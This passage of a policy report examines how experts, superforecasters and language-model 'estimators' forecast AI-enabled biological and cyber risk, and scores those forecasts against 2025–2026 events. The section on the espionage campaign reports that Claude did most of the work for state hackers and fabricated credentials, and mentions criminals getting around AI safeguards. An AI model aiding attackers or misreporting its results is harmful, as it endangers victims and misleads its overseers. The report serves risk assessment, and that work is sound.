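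Those numbers assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck on ordinary events would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. No panel answers that many, so the criticism still applies, but less strongly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring pushes estimates up. A forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, while one who says 1% instead of 0.01% scores only slightly worse if the event doesn't happen. An unsure forecaster does best by reporting the average of the values they consider possible, and large values dominate averages. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 should report 0.37%, nearly four times the middle value. That is the right number for some purposes, such as calculating expected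 deaths, but it will mislead readers who take it as what the forecaster thinks is most likely.

Many people also struggle to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. For an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, these annual probabilities imply 100 and 10 expected deaths a year. But on a ten-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, the two points are less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. The scale that Bruine de Bruin and Carman found useful for ordinary probabilities would not work here without the magnifier they tested alongside it. Lugar's charts also hid such differences, because they put every answer above zero and below 10% into one band.

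Asking for odds instead of percentages can change the answers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the team was surprised by how large this effect was in a survey of the public, though the employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, acknowledged a more general problem in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*: "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

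Experts may give inconsistent answers to related questions. In 2022 the Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast global catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, reports that the median biology expert expected no biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people before 2050. The same group put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, at around 10%. Some of the gap could arise because the second question covered a longer period and included laboratory escapes. Williams suggests that forecasters may also have failed to connect their overall estimates with the ways a catastrophe could happen. Building a risk model is one way to make that connection, because the overall estimate is calculated from the steps leading to the catastrophe.

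The tournament's participants also disagreed about which events to count. Some wanted to include only confirmed attacks with biological weapons, while others wanted to add suspected or attempted ones. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, so they started from a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons.

### When a panel shares its mistakes

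Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only if people make different ones. People who already worry about biological attacks are more likely to become biosecurity experts, and several critics said the same of Lugar's specialists. Booker, in a separate chapter on nuclear war, notes that experts give too much weight to the few facts available and favour outcomes that support their own views. A larger panel drawn from the same group would have the same leanings and a narrower margin of error.

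Surveying both experts and forecasters helps to expose each group's leanings, though it may not show which group is right. In the 2022 tournament, the median biology expert put the risk of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. Only seven biology experts completed the final survey. The superforecasters had earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and Williams thinks it is unclear whether that skill carries over to events decades away.

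Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have begun to replace them with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes giving the models the same structured evidence that human panellists would receive. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* ran a simulated panel alongside a human one. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants were encouraged that such estimates can correlate highly with those of human experts, though some worried that the approach has had little testing.

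Agreement with human experts is a weak test when the experts may be wrong. A model that had copied the 2025 panel's views perfectly would have repeated the panel's mistaken prediction that AI would not pass the virology test until after 2030. Running one model 20 times also differs from asking 20 people, because every run draws on the same training. Using a model in place of experts is easier to defend for questions with known answers, where researchers can score both the model and the experts.

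### Should policymakers use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past events, calculate from a reliable theory, or offer a personal judgement backed by a good track record. They call estimates of AI extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there are no similar past events, there is no reliable theory, and nobody has a track record on anything like it.

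They support this with the 2022 tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of trying to persuade each other, and their written reasons contained plenty of speculation but no quantitative models. They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that an unexplained number does not meet that standard.

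Karger replies that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. A legislator who votes on DNA screening has already assumed that the risk does or doesn't justify the cost. Stating a forecast as a number lets others ask where it came from and lets researchers track how it changes, as central banks do with inflation expectations. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts and the superforecasters might both be wrong, but that their numbers at least give people a starting point for disagreement.

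Critics of forecasting also make implicit forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. This claim compares two probabilities, and readers cannot check it any more easily than an explicit estimate such as 3%.

Numerical forecasts are also easier to track over time than verbal ones. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This success does not fully carry over to epidemics, because the forecasters could see troops gathering and had new evidence every week.

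For forecasting, these attack classes fall somewhere between an invasion and extinction. Analysts can borrow base rates for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker and test some of the steps in a laboratory. The objection about missing reference classes is therefore weaker here than for extinction, though the objection about scoring is just as strong.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasts about AI milestones, which events can confirm or refute fairly quickly, and they want every estimate to come with its evidence and method. Williams suggests asking more short-run questions, such as how many DNA companies will screen their orders or how quickly AI will improve at biology. The virology test and the laboratory trial were questions of this kind, and they revealed two errors within a year. A policymaker given only the panel's 0.3% estimate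 has no basis for judging it. Learning that AI passed a test in 2025 that the panel had not expected it to pass until after 2030 would give them a reason to ask for a new estimate.

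## Building a risk model from parts

When one panel guessed the risk of a human-caused epidemic directly, the middle half of the guesses spanned a factor of 200. People know more about the parts of an attack than about the whole. For example, universities record how many people earn biology doctorates, a trial can measure how many novices finish a laboratory task, and historians have estimated how many people past pandemics killed. A risk model splits an attack into parts like these, gives each a probability or a quantity, and combines them.

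### Six factors

Righetti estimated the risk from lone attackers by multiplying six factors, with separate figures for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates, and everyone else.

| Factor, without AI help | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a good laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
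| Share of those who could also manage the practical side | 67% | 26% or 33% | 26% or 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

His tables disagree about the practical side, so multiplying the rows will not reliably reproduce his published totals.

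The first row is the easiest to check. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti counted only the equivalent of 16 years of graduates, because fewer people took these degrees in the past and older skills fade. He assumed that 60% could afford the equipment and multiplied by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000 people. He rounded this to 100,000, then raised it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

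An attacker's chance of success in the laboratory depends heavily on how long they keep trying. Of attackers who put in a month of work, Righetti expected 32% to last three months, 16% to last six and 8% to last a year. In the forecasting survey he drew on, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. So 16% of these attackers stop between three and six months with a 0.8% chance, 8% stop between six months and a year with a 3.5% chance, and 8% go on for longer with a 7% chance. Multiplying each share by its chance of success and adding the results gives about 1%, the rate in the table.

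More than half of that 1% comes from the few who persist for a year. If an AI system let all of them succeed and helped nobody else, the overall success rate would rise only to about 8%. To raise it further, the AI would have to help people finish within the three to six months that a typical attacker might last.

Multiplying the success rates of successive steps gives the right answer only if each rate describes people who passed the step before. Suppose one applicant in ten passes an airline's written exam and one in ten passes its flying test. If the two results are unrelated, one applicant in 100 passes both, but if the same people pass each test, one in ten does. For the same reason, Righetti raised his estimate of practical success for the few exceptional people who master the laboratory work. One of his reviewers found the two steps "too intertwined" to separate.

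The rates of intent come mostly from reference classes. Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three guesses: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick such a design, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. He rounded the result, 16%, up to 20%. The 40% is less reliable than it looks because survey answers fell into a low cluster and a high cluster, so a middle figure matches neither group. For the number of deaths, he used records of natural pandemics. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

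### Combining ranges instead of numbers

Each figure in the table stands for a range. For example, Righetti put the rate of intent among people with doctorates between 0.03 and 3 per million. He combined the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer drew a random value from each range and multiplied the values, repeating this 100,000 times. The median estimate is the middle result, and the 90% credible interval excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results.

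The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.15%, with an interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. The estimated number of deaths was about 2,000 a year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000.

Multiplying and adding the middle values gives a different answer, partly because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. Righetti's median estimate of the yearly chance of an attack, whether or not it causes an epidemic, is 0.35% from people with doctorates, 0.1% from science graduates and 0.05% from everyone else. These sum to 0.5%, but his median for the three groups combined is about 1%. As a simpler example, suppose each of three groups independently has a two-in-three chance of posing a 0.1% risk and a one-in-three chance of posing a 10% risk. The median for each group is 0.1%, but there is a 70% chance that at least one group poses a 10% risk, so the median of the total is just over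 10%.

The figure of 2.5 million deaths causes a different mismatch, because it is close to an average rather than a median. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million and is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so its median is 1 million, but the largest outbreaks pull its average up to about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 expected deaths a year and multiplying it by 1 million gives 1,500, compared with about 2,000 in the simulation.

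The estimate of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of a very lopsided set of simulated results. If those results are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, their average is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. Someone comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save needs the average.

### Adding AI to the model

Righetti then asked what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. It would cross the first if, in a randomised trial, it raised the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. It would cross the second if graduates in a trial used it to plan an attack and judges from the national security field scored the plans at seven out of nine. In an earlier RAND exercise, teams with only the internet had averaged 3.5.

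If both thresholds are crossed, the median chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% a year (interval 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise to about 14,000 (interval 1,200 to 305,000). These figures assume a gain larger than any that Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found with the chatbots of mid-2025.

The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are graduates and non-scientists, whom Righetti thought much less likely to try than people with doctorates. Without AI, people with doctorates account for about 70% of the attack risk, and AI only doubles their laboratory success rate, from 20% to 40%.

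A rough calculation from the three groups' chances of an attack gives a similar answer. AI doubles the chance for people with doctorates from 0.35% to 0.7%. For science graduates, laboratory success rises elevenfold, and Righetti assumed that twice as many would try once success looked more likely, so their chance rises from 0.1% to 2.2%. For everyone else, a tenfold rise in success and a doubling of intent raise the chance from 0.05% to 1%. The total goes from 0.5% to 3.9%, about eight times as high. If AI had left intent unchanged, the total would have been 2.3%, less than five times as high. A large part of the estimated effect therefore comes from an assumption about motives that neither trial would test.

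The planning threshold, by contrast, doesn't change any number in the model. If AI gets ordinary graduates through the laboratory work, the people who pass that step are no longer exceptional, so a smaller share of them should manage the practical side. AI help with planning should raise that share. Righetti assumed that the two effects roughly cancel and left the rate unchanged. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from his result how much the planning help matters by itself.

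Righetti valued the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. That is the difference between two medians, and the difference between the averages would be several times larger.

### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti paid six subject experts and five superforecasters to go through the model and enter their own ranges. They could also override the result with an overall judgement. The table gives median judgements, with the medians of the reviewers' 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

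| Estimate | Righetti | Six experts | All 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance with AI past both thresholds | 1% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year without AI | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with AI past both thresholds | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

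The experts' estimate of the chance of an epidemic triples in the AI scenario, but the number of deaths they expect rises by less than half. Each cell is a separate median, so the person in the middle for one question may not be in the middle for the next.

The five superforecasters' parameter estimates were close to Righetti's, with a few exceptions. Their estimate of the chance that a graduate would try was about three times his, and they thought fewer non-scientists had the means. Like the experts, they thought that among people who released a virus, those with doctorates would be more likely than novices to cause an epidemic, whereas Righetti used 20% for everyone.

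The similar medians are weaker support than they look. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and worked within his six factors, so they may have started from his numbers. Their answers also varied widely, and on several questions one person's 90% range did not overlap another's. One reviewer did not believe AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another thought it would have a stronger effect than most people expected. A third complained that the method seemed to compound errors, saying "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

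### Which inputs drive the spread

Righetti attributes most of the width of his intervals to two inputs, the rate of intent among people with doctorates and the chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. Each spans a factor of 100 between its 5th and 95th percentiles. Laboratory success among people with doctorates spans a factor of ten, and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic spans a factor of four. On a logarithmic scale, the variances of independent inputs add, so an input that spans a factor of 100 contributes four times as much variance as one that spans a factor of ten. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if a trial measured laboratory success perfectly.

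A trial would still help show what AI adds, because inputs matter more in combination. Righetti varied the graduates' figures while holding everything else at baseline. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised their laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised their rate of intent to one per million, but passed 100,000 when he raised both. Someone who tests only capability and assumes attackers' interest will stay the same could badly underestimate the risk.

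### Nine models of cyberattack

There is more data on hacking than on epidemics, and modellers have broken hacking into finer steps. Righetti's institute, GovAI, has modelled a computer worm. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has covered a wider range of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to leading states conducting espionage, with ransomware, data theft and sabotage of infrastructure in between. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage in dollars when it does.

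Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying out data. They kept only the tactics the attack needed, and experts estimated the chance of success at each, assuming the previous one had succeeded.

Some tactics can succeed by more than one method, and the overall chance of success depends on whether the attacker can try them all. Suppose a fraudulent email works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time. An attacker who can try both gets in 44% of the time if the results are independent, compared with at most 30% for an attacker who must choose one.

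Murray and colleagues laid out the steps as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point holds the probabilities for one event or quantity and has arrows to whatever depends on it. In a network about weather, "rain" would have arrows to "wet pavement" and "open umbrellas", so learning that it is raining raises the probability of both. The AI's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is at the top of the SaferAI networks. A higher score can raise the chance of success at several steps together, which analysts would miss if they estimated each step in isolation.

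The scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts estimated what each factor would be if a given task were the hardest an AI could do. Some of the nine attacks begin with deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests, so for those attacks an expert has to guess how well an AI deceives from how well it exploits software.

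SaferAI invited 43 security experts, and nine took part, using a version of the Delphi method. They covered only one model, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because that model alone took about 50 estimates from each of them over weeks or months. For the other eight models, the researchers used "AI estimators". They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of imaginary security experts and collected an estimate from each. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

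The researchers then ran Monte Carlo simulations, drawing every factor in a run from the same expert's estimates. Mixing experts within a run would often have paired one person's high guess for the number of attackers with another's low guess for the damage. These extremes would have cancelled out, making the final range too narrow.

AI at its October 2025 level raised expected yearly damage above the baseline in seven of the nine models, with the largest rise for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase, and all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

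In the other two models, ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states, AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the AI estimators predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of a fault in the method. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of enormous losses, and the AI estimators tended to replace them with narrow, symmetric ones. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, an average of $5.9 million. If an estimator doubles the typical loss to account for AI and gives a narrow range around $2 million, it cuts the average by about two thirds.

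### Where people and AI estimators disagreed

Murray and colleagues compared human and AI estimates for the same ransomware model. For probabilities, the AI estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the AI estimates were up to 70% lower.

Small differences between estimates compound when a risk model multiplies its inputs. If the AI estimates for the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage are each half the human estimates, the AI total is an eighth of the human total, even if the two groups agree on every probability. In the simulations, the human estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were in some cases more than ten times the AI estimates.

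The AI estimators also agreed with each other more than the people did, but this is weak evidence because one model gave all five sets of answers. The people grew less certain as they considered more capable AI, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such systems. The AI estimators' uncertainty showed no clear pattern. The AI estimators sometimes said that an AI that could do a harder task would help attackers less than one that could do only easier tasks. This is inconsistent, because the researchers had told them the stronger AI could do the easier tasks too.

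The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that a factor's value with AI was a third of its baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. The comparison can't show which group was closer because nobody knows the true values. But it gives a reason to suspect that the eight models without human estimates understate the risk, a possibility Murray and colleagues also raise.

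A check by a single human expert may be more useful than it sounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But this is little evidence that a reviewer would catch errors that the whole field shares.

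### Attackers who adapt

The main objections to such models predate the concern about AI. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a bioterrorism risk assessment based on a long chain of probabilities, in the style of nuclear engineering. A National Academies committee reviewed it in 2008 and advised the department to correct the assessment's faults before basing decisions on it. The committee objected that the assessment gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were equipment failures, although terrorists can watch what defenders do and adapt. It wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent opponents and to use a simpler model.

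Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox went further in 2011, arguing that the probabilities can mislead even if the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated, because the attacker may know things that the experts don't. Suppose experts correctly estimate that one office building in five has an unlocked side door. A burglar who picks a building at random gets in 20% of the time, but one who tries the handles first gets in almost every time, even though the experts' estimate is correct.

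A model that ignores adaptation can also overestimate how much a defence would help. Suppose eight attackers each use a method that works 10% of the time and two each use a method that works 5% of the time, so a defender expects 0.9 successes. If the defender blocks the first method, a model with fixed numbers of attackers predicts 0.1 successes. But if the eight switch to the second method, the defender should expect 0.5, so the defence prevents only half as many successes as the model predicts.

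The modellers accept much of this. Righetti mentions both critiques, and he doubles intent among novices, which crudely allows for attackers who respond to better odds. He suggests later work could link intent and success formally. The SaferAI models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. They also leave out defenders' responses, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Murray and colleagues say modellers will have to keep updating and replacing the models as cybercrime changes.

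These replies do not remove the problem, but its seriousness depends on the question being asked. If attackers adapt about equally well with and without AI, the error affects both estimates, and the ratio between them may still be useful. That assumption is weaker if AI helps attackers find weak points in the defences, as a planning assistant might. The objection is strongest against a model used to choose between defences, since attackers will respond to whichever one the defender picks.

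### Missing routes and false precision

A model built from steps can include only the routes that somebody thought of. Engineers often add a "leak" term for everything else, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Leaving out the other routes hardly matters when the modelled ones are likely to succeed, but they can make up most of the risk when the modelled ones are unlikely to. For example, if two modelled routes each have a 0.1% chance of success, the total is about 0.2%. If the unmodelled routes have a combined chance of 1%, the true total is about 1.2%, six times as high.

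*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a trade-off in breaking an attack into finer steps. An expert who estimates how often skilled hackers get into a network implicitly counts methods they could not list, and asking about each method separately loses that knowledge. But narrower questions can be easier to answer, and the answers show where a defence would help. SaferAI therefore split a step only when the parts seemed easier to estimate than the whole.

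Multiplying probabilities over a long chain of steps can also make the risk look too small. Righetti checked his laboratory estimates by supposing that a protocol has 14 hard steps, each with a 3% chance of error, which gives a 65% chance of finishing. With a 20% chance of error per step, the chance of finishing falls to about 4%. But someone who has completed ten steps is probably better than average and more likely to complete the eleventh, so treating the steps as independent understates that chance.

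Righetti modelled only lone attackers and very small groups, so he calls his result a likely lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities. A company would be wrong to compare his 1% with its limit for all biological risk.

The other common complaint is false precision. In Righetti's tables, the upper end of the AI scenario is 12.75%, although some inputs are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten. The interval covers uncertainty about the inputs but not the possibility that the model is wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and directions of change.

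Like Karger, the modellers still prefer numbers to words, because experts can use numbers to find exactly where they disagree. Righetti's model is available as an online calculator, so a critic can change an input and see how the estimate changes. Numerical predictions can also be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cybercrime by ten and the damage stays flat, the modellers have to explain why. Even the poor records on cybercrime could reveal a tenfold rise, though not a rise of 20%.

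Nobody can check the yearly chance of an epidemic by observation, because telling 0.15% from 1% would take centuries. Researchers can still test some parts of the model. An uplift trial can measure laboratory success, and testers working with the authorities can measure how often DNA suppliers stop a suspicious order. Each result would replace one of the model's guesses, but the two most uncertain would remain: how many people would try and how many would die.

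## How estimates for AI-assisted hacking compared with events

Forecasts of AI-assisted hacking can now begin to be checked against events, which is not yet possible for forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics. The ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* has 5 entries for 2023 and 177 for the first ten and a half months of 2026. Before most of those attacks, two organisations had published or collected dated forecasts. They were the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, and GovAI, which estimated the risk from computer worms.

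### Two forecasts from the British government

NCSC analysts use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, so a reader can score their forecasts almost as if they were given as numbers. "Almost certainly" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected attackers mostly to get better at things they already did, such as writing fraudulent emails, and considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. The agency also rated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack. It expected novices to get much better at deceiving people, from a low base, but no better at moving through a network after breaking in. Only attackers with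 money, expertise and good data would be able to use AI to improve sophisticated operations. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the agency advised keeping that assumption under review.

In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* repeated that attackers would highly likely improve existing methods, not invent new ones. It also predicted that skilled criminals would highly likely find ways around the safeguards on AI models and on commercial tools for testing network security, and sell the results as a service. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027, because skilled attackers would still need to take part. The agency added that "technical surprise is likely", a reasonable warning but nearly impossible to score because it fits almost any outcome.

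### GovAI's forecast of worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines the narrower question of how much AI would raise the risk from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of computers.

The estimate starts from a dataset of 17 major worms. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004, when lone hackers could infect millions of machines. Attacks became rarer after Microsoft and other companies improved email filtering and software updates. Only two worms in the dataset date from since 2009, both from 2017. WannaCry, which North Korea released, did about $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, did about $10 billion. Two attacks in about 16 years give a base rate of roughly 13% a year.

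That figure is very uncertain, because two events in 16 years are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.5 to 45 attacks per century. The two attacks were also not independent, since both used hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked in April 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Counting the one leak instead of the two worms would halve the estimated rate.

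Halstead and Righetti drew a more useful lesson from the leak, which is that the tools were probably the hard part of such attacks. Within two months of getting them, two governments had launched the worst worms in over a decade. The report calls these tools "elite exploits", meaning that they take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. Halstead and Righetti forecast what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers build one in three months of full-time work, using a model that anyone could download, with no safeguards.

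Their risk model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that members could launch a worm by the chance that at least one would want to. It then calculates the chance that at least one class attacks and multiplies that by damage of $1 billion to $150 billion. The top of the range is far above the damage in 2017 because both worms could easily have been worse. A researcher found a switch in WannaCry's code that stopped most of the damage after seven hours.

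The model may understate the chance of an attack in the AI scenario because it assumes that all hackers in a class are equally capable. A 25% chance of capability then means a 25% chance that all of them can build a worm and a 75% chance that none can. If there is an 85% chance that somebody in the class is willing, the chance of an attack is 21%. In reality, some would be able and others wouldn't. The survey put the number of moderately skilled lone hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If a random quarter of them could build a worm, and skill and willingness were unrelated, the chance that at least one was both able and willing would be about 38%. With the superforecasters' median of 99% for willingness, the same correction raises the chance from 25% to 68%. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to model the number of attackers separately.

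Halstead and Righetti ran a small survey alongside the model. Twenty-one people answered in July and August 2025, and 17 in December 2025 and January 2026, of whom only four were experts and the rest superforecasters. The second wave let respondents revise their estimates after Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in November 2025. Estimates differed most on who would want to release a worm. For criminal gangs and similar groups of about ten experienced hackers, Halstead and Righetti put the yearly chance at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%.

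The answers on overall risk were closer. The risk model implied that AI with this ability would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage, and two direct estimates put the risk at three to five times the baseline. The median expert expected the ability to arrive in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029.

### The espionage campaign and its critics

Anthropic's disclosure came six months after the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. The company said that the hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. By its account, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only four to six important decisions in each operation.

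Security researchers questioned this because the company had published few of the technical traces that usually let other defenders confirm such a report, and because most of the attempted break-ins had failed. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If an AI sends thousands of requests while a person makes five decisions, the AI does nearly all the work by volume, but the operation may still depend on those five decisions.

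Anthropic itself supplied some of the evidence against a more alarming reading. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, noted the company's admission that the chatbot had made up usernames and passwords and had presented public information as stolen secrets. Checking for such errors uses up some of the time the AI saves an attacker. ICAEW also cited Google research from about the same time, which concluded that existing AI hacking tools were not very successful and were still being tested.

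The critics had good reason to doubt that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but less reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since the company had the attackers' conversations and gained little by admitting that its product had helped spies. An analyst could accept the case as a real attack involving AI and treat AI's share of the work as unknown.

### The autumn of 2026

According to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the number of nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain had held fairly steady since October 2025, although most now came from hostile governments rather than criminals.

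In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates. But on 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had still not seen more exploitation of the flaws AI was uncovering.

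Three weeks later the agency announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described hackers running AI agents with software that security testers had built to check their clients' defences. The agents ran on cheap models that anyone can download, or on access bought from illegal resellers. They worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little. One such program was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

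The NCSC stressed that the attacks were ordinary. They exploited no new weaknesses, the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency cautioned that future versions might be stealthier.

### Scoring the forecasts

The table scores each method separately.

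| Method | Timing | Volume | Novelty | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of NCSC analysts | Right for 2024; undecided for 2027 | Right about the direction; AI's share unknown | Right | Undecided |
| Base rate of past worms | Gave no date | Untested | Did not cover the attacks that rose | Untested |
| Risk model of worms | Gave no date | Untested | Did not cover the attacks that rose | Untested |
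| Survey on worms | Probably too late | Untested | Did not cover the attacks that rose | Untested |

The NCSC's 2024 forecast that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 fits the record, since AI only assisted a human in every 2024 case in the ledger. The 2025 forecast is harder to score because only an attack that is fully automated, end-to-end and advanced would count against it. The espionage campaign was advanced, but people still made the important decisions. The attacks of autumn 2026 were highly automated but simple. The forecast therefore still holds as worded, though the period it covers has not ended. Even so, a company director who took it in 2025 as a reason to delay preparing for automated hacking would have been unprepared for these attacks.

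Even if an attack the agency had called "unlikely" had clearly occurred, that would not have discredited its method, because "unlikely" allows for a chance of around 30%. If a rival had put the chance at 60%, the attack would have been only two-to-one evidence for the rival's estimate.

The survey's dates look less accurate. Halstead and Righetti wrote that AI had been weak at building exploits when they ran the survey and had improved dramatically with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, so the dates "now appear conservative". If the ability arrived that year, the median superforecaster's date was three years too late and the median expert's was five years too late. The epidemic panel's dates for the virology test were also years too late.

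However, the survey question has not formally resolved. It was about the results of a study of hackers using AI. Halstead and Righetti do not think its conditions have been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. They also had not examined the model's abilities in depth, though they could not rule out that a downloadable version would meet the conditions. A forecast that depends on a study can come true late because nobody has run the study.

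Capability has kept rising since. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. That test measured what models can do by themselves, whereas the survey was about what moderately skilled people can do with them. The two can differ, as they did in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

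The June 2026 warning was the most accurate on timing, since attacks began to rise about three months later. It was also the easiest to get right, because officials could already see what the newest models could do. The 3 November warning predicted a rise that, by the agency's later account, had begun in September, so it was closer to a late description than a forecast.

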